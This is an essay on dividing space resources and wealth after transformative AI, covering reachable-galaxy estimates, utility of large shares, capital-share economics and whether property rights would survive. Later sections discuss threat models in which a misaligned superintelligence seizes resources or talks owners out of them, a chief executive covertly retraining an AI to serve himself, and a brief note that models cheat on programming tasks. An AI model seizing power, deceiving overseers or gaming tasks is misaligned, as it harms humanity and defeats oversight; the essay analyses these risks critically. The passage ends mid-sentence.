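# Sharing resources after transformative AI: fair allocation, personal shares of the future, and donating to existential risk work

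## What would be divided and what a share would be worth

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If it comes, and if people remain in charge of it, it could make humanity enormously rich and let it settle the rest of the Solar System and eventually other galaxies. Almost none of that territory belongs to anyone yet. Unless people at some point agree on how to divide it, it will go to whoever arrives first.

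Two practical decisions are hard to make without a rough idea of how large a share of the future could be and how much it would benefit its owner. Voters and officials have to judge whether a proposed division of the benefits and harms of transformative AI is fair. People with savings have to decide whether to keep them, hoping they will grow into a large share of the future, or donate them to work on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

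Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. AI is aligned if it reliably does what its designers or users intend, and misaligned otherwise. Space resources are the matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilisation starting from here could ever reach. Some writers call them the cosmic endowment. A personal share is the fraction of the world's wealth, or of space resources, that one person controls.

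### Why people began to talk about owning galaxies

In 2025 and 2026, private ownership of moons and galaxies moved from science fiction into economic debate. The argument is roughly that once AI and robots can do all the work, including building more robots, output will no longer depend on the number of available workers, and the income will go to the owners of the machines. The machines can also go where people cannot easily go. If today's property law survives these changes, someone who owns stock in an AI company now may later be able to trade it for a moon, or for much more.

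Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies* (January 2026), names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner among the people who take such trades seriously. Lermen thinks they are wrong, because property rights rest on force and a superintelligence would have more of it than any owner or state. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that property may not survive, but that its survival deserves attention as one scenario among many. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander describes a future that bothers many people in this debate, in which a few immortal trillionaires control most of the cosmic endowment forever, even if a little redistribution lets everyone else live like kings.

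In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked what it would take to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does, and that machines can perform any task a person can. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet, turn the rock into more solar collectors, put those in orbit around the Sun and use the extra power to mine faster. Because the growth compounds, they use up Mercury in about 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four. The collectors then power launchers that fire two probes at each galaxy. Each probe weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of it a fusion rocket for braking, and carries a 30-gram device that builds copies of itself on arrival. Launching all the probes at 80% of the speed of light takes about as much energy as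 the Sun puts out in six hours.

This requires no new physics, but it does require a vast amount of skilled work on a planet where nobody can live. Transformative AI would supply that work. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the necessary machines within the next few millennia. Someone who expects superintelligence within decades will expect the rest of the timetable to be earlier too.

Research groups have started to treat the division of space as a policy question. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, an institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI, lists better decisions about space governance among its priorities. It warns that a single country or company could use a temporary technical lead to grab the unowned resources of the Solar System, which include perhaps a billion times the energy available on Earth, and so make its lead permanent. Forethought's *A nightwatchman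 on every probe* examines how owners in different galaxies could enforce their property rights. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction, comes with a scheme for allocating space.

### How much is within reach

The reachable part of the universe is finite because space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. A ship sent to a sufficiently distant galaxy would never arrive, because the remaining distance would grow faster than the ship could cover it. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth now can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. He multiplies the volume of that sphere by a recent estimate of the density of galaxies, gets about 17.5 billion galaxies, and rounds up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. These galaxies hold between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars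 in total. They make up less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle observe today.

Slower ships can reach far fewer galaxies. A ship that maintains a fraction $F$ of the speed of light gets $F$ times as far as light would, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so the number of reachable galaxies falls to $F^3$ of the maximum. At 10% of light speed, a civilisation can reach a thousandth of the maximum, about 20 million galaxies.

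Armstrong and Sandberg arrive at lower figures: 116 million galaxies for probes that leave at 50% of light speed, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. Even the fastest case falls far short of 20 billion, partly because they count only "bright" galaxies and so assume about 2.4 times fewer galaxies in a given volume than Ord does. Most of the remaining gap comes from how the ships travel. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast the whole way, and the expansion of space gradually slows them, so a probe launched at 99% of light speed gets about 13.3 billion light years out. Ord's cube rule assumes that ships speed up again along the way. For a launch at 50% of light speed, coasting halves the range and therefore reduces the number of galaxies reached by around seven-eighths.

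An equal share is then the number of galaxies divided by about 8 billion people.

| Assumption | Reachable galaxies | Equal share per person |
|---|---|---|
| Ships keep up 10% of light speed (Ord) | 20 million | 0.0025, or one galaxy for 400 people |
| Launch at 50% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 116 million | 0.015, or one for about 70 people |
| Launch at 80% (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 762 million | 0.095, or one for about 10 people |
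| Close enough to go and come back at light speed (Ord) | 2 billion | 0.25 |
| Launch at 99% (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 4.13 billion | 0.52 |
| One way at light speed (Ord) | 20 billion | 2.5 |

An equal share ranges from 1/400 of a galaxy to two and a half galaxies, and most of that range comes from differences in how fast ships can go. The row for return trips matters to people who want to visit their share and come back, because neither a traveller nor a radio message can ever return to Earth from beyond that distance.

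Counting in galaxies is a bit misleading, though, because galaxies vary hugely in size and most are much smaller than the Milky Way. Ord roughly estimates the light output of the Milky Way at about $4 \times 10^{37}$ watts and that of the whole reachable universe at about $4 \times 10^{46}$ watts, so its 20 billion galaxies emit only as much light as a billion Milky Ways. On that measure, the most generous equal share, 2.5 galaxies, comes to $5 \times 10^{36}$ watts, or an eighth of the Milky Way's output.

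How much of this anyone could use is very uncertain. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas so thin that it may be useless. But stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, so owners might get far more energy from a star than it would emit by shining. Errors of this kind change the size of everyone's share but not the proportions. The estimates could also fail entirely if the expansion of space does not keep accelerating, in which case these limits no longer apply, or if somebody else already lives out there.

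An equal share would be large even in much more modest futures. If nobody ever leaves the Milky Way, which has about 250 billion stars, each person's share is about 31 stars. If nobody leaves the Solar System, it is an eight-billionth of the Sun's output, or nearly $5 \times 10^{16}$ watts. That is about 4,000 times the power that humanity controls today, which Ord puts at 12 trillion watts.

The shrinking supply of reachable galaxies is not a good reason to rush to claim them. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. Humanity could debate a fair division for a thousand years and lose 3,000 galaxies out of 20 billion.

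### What a thousand times more would add

How much an unequal division matters depends on how much a person who already has plenty gains from extra resources. Let $x$ be the power someone controls, in watts, and $u(x)$ how good it is for her to have it. Three simple assumptions about $u$ cover most views on the subject.

Satiable preferences can be almost fully met with a modest amount of resources. A simple formula for their value is $u(x) = x/(x+k)$, where $x$ is the amount of resources and $k$ is the amount that half satisfies the person. The value approaches 1 as $x$ grows. Under logarithmic preferences, $u(x) = \log_{10} x$, every tenfold increase adds the same value, whether it takes someone from poverty to comfort or from one galaxy to ten. Under linear preferences, $u(x) = x$, doubling the resources always doubles their value.

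Now compare a person who has the equal share of $5 \times 10^{36}$ watts with one who has a thousand times that. (The choice of $k$ below is an assumption, and a generous one.)

Suppose the satiable person is so demanding that the entire output of the Sun would leave her only half satisfied. The equal share is about 13 billion Suns, which would bring her within one ten-billionth of maximum satisfaction. A thousand shares could add no more than that gap.

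For the logarithmic person, having a thousand times more than the equal share means three more tenfold steps. Humanity uses 12 trillion watts, or 1,500 watts per person, and the equal share is 33.5 tenfold steps above that. The extra galaxies therefore add about 9% to what she gained from the equal share.

They add 999 equal shares for the person who values resources linearly. These matter far more to her than anything that has happened to her so far, including the increase from 1,500 watts to the light of billions of suns.

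The same difference appears if each person must choose between the equal share for certain and a gamble that gives them a thousand shares if they win and returns them to 1,500 watts if they lose. The linear person should take any chance of winning better than one in a thousand. The logarithmic person should want about a 92% chance of winning, and the satiable person should refuse unless the risk of losing is below one in ten billion. The three could agree on every fact about cosmology and AI and still want very different plans for the future.

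### Lifespans and the Andromeda question

People who are untroubled by private ownership of galaxies often ask what anyone would do with Andromeda. They would accept at once a thousand times their present wealth and an end to ageing, for themselves and the people they love, whoever owned the galaxies. They are thinking of ordinary wants such as health, a good house, company and interesting days. These wants can be fully satisfied, and by the figures above, a share of the Sun would be enough to do it.

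The "modest amount" may be larger than it sounds. People in rich countries rarely die of famine now, but some still die because they lack a rationed drug or a place to live, since ending the old shortages exposed new ones. In terms of the formula, $k$ may rise as societies get richer, but it would have to rise enormously before a share equal to an eighth of the Milky Way was too small.

The more serious reply is about lifespans rather than mansions. A mind needs usable energy to keep running, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one. Extra years of life do not obviously lose their value the way extra floor space does, and the number of years available grows almost in proportion to the resources. On this view, someone who owns one galaxy while her neighbours own a thousand each will run out of life about a thousand times sooner than they do, only because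 of how wealth happened to be distributed when AI arrived.

A mind that draws power $P$ from a store of energy $E$ lasts for a time $E/P$, so a thousand times as much energy lets it live a thousand times as long. A star of half the Sun's mass, the average in Ord's estimate, turns at most a thousandth of that mass into light, or about $9 \times 10^{43}$ joules. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. If somebody could store that light without loss, one such star would keep one brain going for about $10^{35}$ years, and the equal share includes billions of stars.

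At that point nobody will die from lack of energy. People will die from accidents or the slow decay of whatever their minds run on, and it isn't clear that 999 more shares would help much with either, though they might buy more backups. The claim that life grows in proportion to resources works best for a person who wants to become something much larger, such as a mind that thinks a billion times faster or a great many copies of herself. Some people do want this, but it is different from wanting not to die.

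The value of a share also depends heavily on when its owner uses it. Erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord notes that in about 500 billion years each joule could in principle do a trillion times as much computing as it can today, although hardware may never work in such cold and other physicists have questioned the idea. If it does work, an owner of one galaxy who waits will get a billion times more thinking done than an owner of a thousand galaxies who uses all their energy now. If both wait, the owner of a thousand galaxies will get a thousand times more done.

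The lifespan argument depends on the premise that a later year is worth as much as an earlier one. In its favour, a good year presumably feels as good in the millionth century as in the first, and people in good health seldom want to stop living. Against it, memories fill up, experiences repeat, and the being alive after $10^{35}$ years may have so little in common with the original owner that her happiness benefits the owner no more than a stranger's would. Nobody has lived past 122, so there is little evidence either way. If the value of further years declines, even slowly, long life belongs with the logarithmic or satiable wants.

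Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different wants, and one person can have both kinds. Suppose that comfort, health and company are worth 1 to someone when fully met, and that the linear part of what she wants is worth a thousandth of that at the equal share. With one share she has a total of 1.001, and with a thousand shares she has 2, so her life goes about twice as well. If the linear part is worth a millionth instead, the same increase takes her from 1.000001 to 1.001, which she would hardly notice. How much a large fortune would improve her life can therefore depend on the size of a small linear want, and introspection is a poor way to tell a thousandth from a millionth.

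These curves also don't capture the worry that Andromeda's owner could push other people around. His ability to do so depends on how much more he has than they do, and the worry would remain even if everyone's own wants were fully met.

The most convincing examples of linear wants have little to do with the owner's own life. A utilitarian, who thinks the best outcome is the one with the most happiness, has a use for every galaxy, because a new happy life does not repeat earlier ones in the way that another year of one person's very long life might repeat the years before it. But she does not need to own the galaxies herself, as long as whoever owns them fills them with happy lives.

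## Working out what share today's wealth would become

If property rights hold, people who are rich when transformative AI arrives would stay rich until they spend or lose their money. A personal share of the future would then grow out of ordinary savings, and its starting size is easy to work out. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* sorts adults in 56 countries and territories into four wealth bands, which together held about $518 trillion at the end of 2025. UBS estimates that these places hold over 92% of the world's wealth, so the world total could be as high as $560 trillion.

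A person with $100,000 owns about 2 parts in 10 billion of the world's wealth. An equal share for each of 8 billion people is 1.25 parts in 10 billion, or about $65,000, so she starts with roughly one and a half equal shares. The median American adult has $69,000 and starts with about one. Mean wealth among American adults is ten times the median. About 42% of the adults in the sample have less than $10,000, which is under a sixth of an equal share.

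If people split the reachable galaxies in proportion to today's wealth, a person would get one galaxy for about every $26,000 they own, using Ord's estimate that 20 billion galaxies are reachable. If ships leave at half the speed of light and can reach only 116 million galaxies, the figure rises to about $4.5 million. A person with $100,000 would get nearly four galaxies in the first case and about a forty-fifth of one in the second.

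Galaxies are not for sale, and these prices assume that buyers will eventually get them in proportion to what they can pay. That assumption could easily be wrong, because launching probes takes so little energy that an owner with a modest lead could in principle send them everywhere before anyone else sent one.

### Why capital used to limit its own returns

People's shares of total wealth would stay the same only if everyone's wealth grew at the same rate. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the growth economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that the rates would differ and that a small group would end up with nearly everything.

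The calculation starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality keeps growing until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts it. Rich people save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned more on each dollar than smaller ones, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

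Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because capital (everything productive except labour, such as machines, buildings and software) needed workers. A delivery firm with ten drivers gains a lot from its tenth van and almost nothing from its eleventh. If all van owners keep putting their savings into more vans, the rent on a van falls and drivers' wages rise. Once the rent falls faster than the number of vans grows, the owners as a group earn less than before.

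How strongly this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, $\sigma$ is 2. In the usual model with a constant $\sigma$, where $K$ is the amount of capital, $L$ the amount of labour and $c$ a constant,

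$$\frac{\text{income of capital}}{\text{income of labour}} = c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. As capital per worker grows, this share falls if $\sigma$ is below 1 and rises if $\sigma$ is above 1. Suppose the share starts at 40% and capital per worker grows a hundredfold. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the share falls below 1%. With $\sigma = 2$, it rises to 87%, and another hundredfold increase takes it to 98.5%.

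The historical evidence favours a value below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that the capital share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, and that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests labour was the scarce input. If machines could already multiply without workers, each improvement in technology would permanently speed up growth, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

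### What full automation changes

A company with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van unless the van can drive itself. Similarly, if machines can do every job, including building more machines, owners can keep adding them without running short of workers. The return on capital then falls slowly or not at all, and capital's share of income approaches 1.

In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines could make every good, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. Some people might still have jobs, even very well-paid ones, but their wages would be a vanishing share of a much larger total income.

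Income would then depend on the ownership of capital, which is far more unequal than income is today. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Their earlier wealth figure was 0.83, from an older UBS report that is no longer online, and UBS now gives 0.77. If everyone held the same mix of assets, a capital share of 1 would raise the income Gini to about 0.75.

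People hold very different assets, though. The poorest half of Americans have about half of their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house doesn't help build or run robots. Stocks are a better claim on an automated economy, but the Gini coefficient of stock ownership is probably well over 0.9. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded stock, the next 9% own 39%, and the other 90% own 7%.

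Many of the fastest-growing companies don't sell stock to the public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. One likely reason is that more of a firm's value now lies in secret technology. Large investors can examine it before they buy, but small investors can't, so they won't pay as much. Trammell and Patel suggest that for all these reasons the income Gini could settle around 0.95 even if everyone saved and earned at the same rate from then on. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

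Their prediction that a few people end up with nearly everything also depends on the fact that some people will save a larger part of their income than others, for whatever reason, and some will earn higher returns. Today work limits this concentration of wealth, because young people can save out of their pay and founders of new companies can overtake old fortunes. After full automation, nobody can rebuild a lost fortune by working, and the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns. Wealthy families could also use trusts to stop their heirs from spending the money. Over a long enough time, wealth goes to those who start rich, save the most, earn the highest returns and can commit to keep saving.

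Wealth also goes to those who take the right amount of risk. The Kelly rule is a formula for investing so that the logarithm of wealth grows as fast as possible on average. Suppose a yearly investment triples half the time and otherwise loses everything. Its average gain is 50%. Someone who puts in all her money every year has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left after ten years, though she would then have about 59,000 times what she started with. If she follows the Kelly rule, she puts in a quarter of her money each year, and her wealth typically grows by about 6% a year. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone has the same saving rate and the same investments to choose from, those who roughly follow the Kelly rule almost certainly end up with almost all the wealth.

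### What $100,000 would turn into

Let $s_0$ be someone's share of the world's wealth at the start, $g$ the yearly growth rate of her wealth after she has paid for what she consumes, and $\bar g$ the growth rate of the world's wealth. After $T$ years her share is

$$s_T = s_0\, e^{(g-\bar g)T}$$

How much a person's share changes depends only on the difference between the growth rate of her wealth and that of the world's. If the person with $100,000 gets one percentage point a year more than average for 100 years, her share grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, from 1.9 parts in 10 billion to 5.2. That is about four equal shares if the population stays the same. With one point less than average, her share would fall to 0.7 parts in 10 billion, a little over half an equal share.

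| Yearly advantage | Share multiplies in 30 years by | In 100 years by | In 300 years by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.3 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 2 points | 1.8 | 7.4 | 400 |
| 5 points | 4.5 | 150 | 3.3 million |

A disadvantage of the same size divides the share by the same number. The table also gives a rough idea of how long wealth could take to concentrate. If a group owns 1% of the world's wealth and its wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, it needs about 460 years to own half. With a five-point lead, it needs about 92 years.

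If growth is very fast, some people's wealth could plausibly grow several percentage points a year faster than others'. Suppose capital returns 30% a year and nobody earns wages. The wealth of a person who reinvests 90% of her income then grows 27% a year, compared with 24% for someone who reinvests 80%.

Living costs alone could open a much larger gap. If the person with $100,000 has no wage, earns a 30% return and spends $20,000 a year, paying those expenses forever takes the return on $67,000, so only a third of her savings is growing. The same expenses would take the return on less than 0.1% of a $100 million fortune. If her return were 10%, she would run out of money in seven years.

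Some evidence suggests that the wealth of richer people is growing faster today, but it is hard to interpret. UBS finds that the total wealth of people with more than $5 million has grown by 6.1% a year since 2000 after inflation, against 4% for people with $1 million to $5 million. If that two-point gap lasted a century, the richer group's wealth would grow about sevenfold relative to the other group's. But most of the growth above $5 million came from more people crossing that line, so the figures don't show that individual rich people earned an extra two points a year.

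Which assets someone holds during the transition could matter more than a century of small differences in annual returns. Suppose the world's wealth grows a hundredfold, stocks grow with it, and houses only double in price. Someone with $50,000 in stocks and $50,000 in a house would see her share fall by about half, to slightly less than an equal share. Someone whose AI stocks grew ten times as much as the world's wealth would gain as much as from 230 years of a one-percentage-point advantage in annual returns.

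### A rising capital share need not reach 100%

The economist Albrecht (2026) replied within two weeks in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. He finds it plausible that AI will make machines a better substitute for workers and raise the capital share. But he does not think the share must therefore reach 100%, because it could rise from 30% to 70% and stop.

On his account there are two ways for labour's part to vanish. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, so that there is no task left in the economy where humans have even a comparative advantage. Otherwise capital has to grow without limit while workers still earn something. People will keep adding to capital only while the return covers both depreciation and their own impatience, which is the return they require for putting off consumption. Let $A$ be what another dollar of capital adds to yearly output when there is already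 an enormous amount of it. If $\delta$ is the yearly rate of depreciation and $\rho$ is impatience, unlimited growth requires

$$A > \delta + \rho$$

Albrecht puts impatience at 3% to 5% a year. Ordinary wear might reduce capital's value by 5% a year, but AI hardware also loses value because next year's model is better, which could add another 20% to 30%. With total depreciation of 30% and impatience of 3%, new capital would have to return more than 33% a year before depreciation, forever, however much capital already existed. The fast progress that lets machines replace workers also raises this required return, because it makes existing machines obsolete.

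He is right that a rising capital share can stop short of 100%, but the argument from obsolescence is weaker than it looks. Machines become obsolete because newer ones do the same work for less. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and robot prices fall by 30% a year. A buyer needs about $33,000 a year from it to cover the loss in value and her impatience. Ten years later, an equally capable robot costs about $2,800 and needs to earn only about $930 a year. That is still 33% of the price, but far less for the same work. If progress stops, so does obsolescence, leaving only wear. Obsolescence can slow the growth of capital for a long time, but it is hard to see how it could stop it permanently.

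Scarce land, energy and materials are a better reason to expect a limit. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, and expect that share to approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Workers would not benefit from that, and someone who had invested only in robots and owned no land might not either.

Buyers could also lose interest in what machines make, a possibility the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell discussed with Patel in 2026. If people tire of machine-made goods faster than output grows, they will spend most of their money on services they want from a human, and labour's share of income could even rise. Imas described an experiment in which people paid much more for a one-off print by a human artist than for one by an AI. The human-made print lost much of its extra value when buyers learned there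 were 500 copies.

Trammell still expects the capital share to rise, though he thinks it could fall. A medieval Mongolian economist might have predicted that people would soon have enough yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their income on singers, but people invented new things to buy instead. Computing is a reason for doubt, because the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has shrunk.

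Even if most people do tire of machine-made goods, those who don't could end up owning most of the wealth because they save more. Someone with satiable preferences has little reason to keep investing once she is comfortable, while someone with linear preferences still has reason to. What people with linear preferences want to buy would then determine where most of the income goes. Imas replied that past tycoons usually wanted admiration, and spent or gave away their money to get it. Patel thinks they parted with their money because they were going to die.

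### What each scenario would mean for savers

Albrecht uses three scenarios to discuss wages and taxes, but they also have quite different consequences for people deciding what to do with their savings.

In Scenario A the future resembles the past, and hardly anyone turns a modest sum into a large permanent share of wealth. Production still needs workers, and capital's share of income stays around 30% to 40%. A small saver's prospects depend mainly on her wages, and if she has $100,000 today, others can catch up by saving from their pay. An early AI investor may still become very rich if she chose the right company. But her returns fall towards normal as capital accumulates, and her heirs have to compete with other people's savings and new companies.

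In Scenario B, machines replace workers easily, but capital eventually stops growing relative to labour. The capital share might reach 70%. If the world's income grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%, total wages are still five times what they are now. A small saver can keep adding to her $100,000 from her wages, so starting late is not disastrous. The early AI investor makes most of her gain during the transition. If her $100,000 grows ten times as much as the world's wealth, she ends up with about 15 equal shares. To hold on to them, she has to keep moving her money out of hardware and companies that newer ones are replacing.

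Scenario C follows Trammell and Patel in assuming that capital grows without limit and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. The small saver's share is then what she owned at the start, less her living costs and adjusted for her returns. With a broad stock fund and low expenses, she might keep one or two equal shares. If she owns only a house, her share falls towards zero. If the early AI investor reaches 15 equal shares and then earns two percentage points a year more than everyone else, he has more than 100 after a century.

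Even in Scenario C, the small saver could live very well. Trammell pointed out in the conversation with Patel that when returns are high and machine-made goods are getting cheaper, small savings soon buy a lot of consumption. Her standard of living can rise sharply even as her share of the world's wealth shrinks, and if her preferences are satiable, her standard of living is most of what matters to her.

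Much also depends on whether ordinary people can invest in the whole economy. Patel suggested that the Rockefellers' heirs do not own everything today partly because there were no index funds, which hold a little of every large company. Without them, a fortune that missed the few big winners fell behind. He worried that private AI companies are making broad investing harder again. Trammell was less worried, saying that well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, is private, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably sell shares to the public before long. He expects access to widen over time. If he is right, small savers could get close to the average return, and the remaining differences would come mostly from how much people spend.

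Getting a much larger share than that would require a gamble. For people who start with little and want a large share, Trammell and Patel recommend investing early, in private AI firms if possible, and with unusual tolerance for risk, though they say such a person will probably go broke. The advice suits someone with linear preferences, but most people with $100,000 would do better to keep it in the market, since losing it could leave them with no income in Scenario C.

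### Whether the capital share is rising yet

American workers' share of output has fallen, which is the direction Trammell and Patel predict. Workers received 53.0% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). In early 2000 they received 63.9% (Popular Information, 2026). Across the whole economy, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

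Whether AI is the cause is much less clear. Most of the fall since 2000 happened before AI could do much work. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the reasons for the long decline. Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026) traces the recent productivity gains mostly to a decade of automation, capital spending and slower hiring after the pandemic.

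The size of the fall is also disputed. In the conversation with Patel, Imas mentioned research that finds no fall in labour's share when the accounting rules are kept the same. Some of the output that doesn't go to workers also replaces worn-out and obsolete equipment, so it isn't profit. If companies have to replace their chips every few years, labour's share can fall without owners getting richer.

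At the average pace since 2000, labour's share of business output would take about 130 years to reach zero. At the pace of the past year, when it fell by nearly one percentage point, it would take about 60. Neither number is a forecast, because a decline that stops at 30% would look the same for decades as one that continues to zero. Better evidence for Scenario C would be returns on new machines staying high while the number of machines grows many times over.

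## Judging whether ownership would survive

Trammell and Patel expect wealth to concentrate after full automation, and Patel describes the result as the descendants of today's most patient AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this follows from their premises but points out that they leave several of them unstated. The universe must remain habitable for people. People must own most of the capital and be able to manage it sensibly while surrounded by much better minds. Their property rights must also last indefinitely and hold at any scale. He adds one premise that the essay does discuss, that governments do not redistribute much.

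For shares bought today to become a large personal share of the future, four conditions have to hold together:

1. Humans survive.
2. Humans, rather than AIs, hold the capital.
3. Some authority recognises and enforces their claims.
4. That authority does not redistribute what they own.

The third and fourth conditions are hard to meet together, because any authority strong enough to protect someone's claim to a galaxy is probably also strong enough to tax it.

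### The argument from force

Lermen's case against owning galaxies is mostly about the third condition. Property rights are entries in government databases, and people with enough power have often ignored them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. A misaligned superintelligence could keep the universe for itself, and Lermen sees no reason for it to give the universe to humans who might later replace it with another AI. It might not even need to break the law, because it could talk owners into signing their property away.

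Some of his critics replied that property is older than governments. Wolf packs mostly stay out of each other's territory, and the biologist John Maynard Smith showed with a simple model why animals might behave this way. Suppose a challenger has a probability $p$ of winning a fight over a prize worth $V$, and the loser suffers an injury that costs $C$. Attacking is then worth

$$pV - (1-p)C$$

If the challenger and the owner are evenly matched and the harm from injury is three times the value of the prize, attacking is worth $-V$, so the challenger does better to leave the owner alone. But if the challenger wins 999 times out of 1,000, attacking is worth $0.996V$. The model explains why equals respect each other's property, but in it the weak have very little protection from the strong.

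Several AIs of similar strength might therefore respect each other's property. Lermen agrees, but he doubts they would extend this respect to humans' property. People similarly ignore the marks dogs leave on trees to claim territory when they build a road.

A misaligned AI might still care about people a little. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which AIs keep almost all space resources but leave humanity enough to live well, because doing so takes almost nothing from them. If people kept only the Sun, each person's equal share of its output would still be thousands of times the power that all of humanity controls now. Losing the rest of space would hardly matter to someone with satiable preferences, but someone with linear preferences would lose nearly everything she had hoped for. Critics answer that AIs might not make even so small a sacrifice, since a billionaire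 could give any stranger a few dollars and usually doesn't.

An aligned AI might not preserve today's fortunes either. Lermen argues that an AI acting in everyone's interests would have no reason to keep the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived, so the people who hurried to build it could end up with nothing.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied in the comments that Lermen had left out the kind of alignment companies are working on. He agreed that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. He thinks an AI that redistributes all wealth out of benevolence is possible but unlikely. His reason, given in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, is that a company always has an interest in telling its AI to follow the company, and a government in telling it to follow the government.

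AI companies now write a specification, a document describing how their AI should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the AI to follow it. Alexander expects these documents to keep telling AIs to serve their users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board, which would probably give the government a role once officials saw what was at stake. These are roughly the instructions one would give a good remote worker, and he doubts there will be much time to change them between the stage when AIs work like remote workers and superintelligence. In this scenario, policymakers would ask their AIs for advice and mostly follow it. Existing law and money would survive because nobody had time to replace them and because the people in charge would be rich themselves.

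Lermen replied that OpenAI wrote its specification for chatbots. Training an AI to give approved answers to ordinary requests may not make it understand the document, let alone want to follow it when it has a real chance to take over. Another commenter noted that models trained this way still cheat on programming tasks. Alexander conceded that current models do not follow their specifications reliably. But he argued that if people survive, somebody will have found a method that works, and an improved version of the current method is as good a candidate as any.

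That makes his argument relevant to the third condition and almost irrelevant to the first. It gives a reason to expect that humans might keep their bank accounts if they survive, but it doesn't make their survival more likely.

### Whether a chief executive could take everything

If an AI obeys a specification, whoever controls the specification may control everything else. Lermen describes a hypothetical chief executive who has aligned a superintelligence to himself. His board has the legal right to dismiss him, but he probably wouldn't leave if it invoked that right.

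Alexander thinks a chief executive would find it difficult to get that far. If the executive wrote his own supremacy into the AI's public specification, shareholders and the government would object. If he secretly trained the AI on a different specification, he would need help from the people who train and test it. Alexander points out that earlier alignment teams at OpenAI criticised its chief executive, quit and founded competitors. The executive would have to replace such people with loyal and extremely competent ones, then keep the secret for months while they retrained every important model. His company would also need a large enough lead that no rival or government could stop it. If he started early, he would have to work with a worse safety team for years, and if he waited, the government would be watching him closely.

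Other commenters thought this was too optimistic. Stalin won control of the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to the right posts, and a chief executive appoints people all the time. Alexander replied that Stalin, unlike a chief executive, could have his critics killed and had no stronger authority above him. The plot could also proceed in steps that each look harmless. For instance, the executive might keep the digital key that marks a specification as official, then swap the document at the last moment. It may also be easier for a whole company to turn an AI against the rest of the world than for one man to turn it against his company.

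Alexander concluded that a chief executive could not do it alone and would need some existing government and business leaders, who might include his company's largest shareholders. Such a group might keep money in use for the same reasons such people do now.

This is plausible, but it makes everyone else's property depend on the goodwill of a small committee. People who seize power together would more naturally split the gains equally among themselves than divide them by shareholding, which would give most of the gains to investors who had taken no part. One commenter defended the idea, arguing that a board might feel bound to the shareholders who elected it, but even he put the chance of a division among shareholders at only 1% or 2%.

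### Owners who contribute nothing

Ownership could also fail without a coup or violence. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares future humans with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital, ran the government and lived on rents, and they could afford the large investments that the new factories and railways needed. They still lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries peacefully.

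Part of the reason was that the best investments were new. A factory owner could start with a small loan, reinvest his profits and overtake a duke without needing the duke's money. Landowners knew what a field would yield but had little idea what a factory on it would earn, so they could not charge a rent that captured the difference. Shareholders have a similar problem with managers, who know the business far better than they do. The problem would get worse if the managers were AIs that thought faster than any shareholder could follow.

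The essay then argues that even a small leak is enough. Suppose that in each round of investment a fraction $a$ of what humans own passes to AIs. After $n$ rounds the human share is

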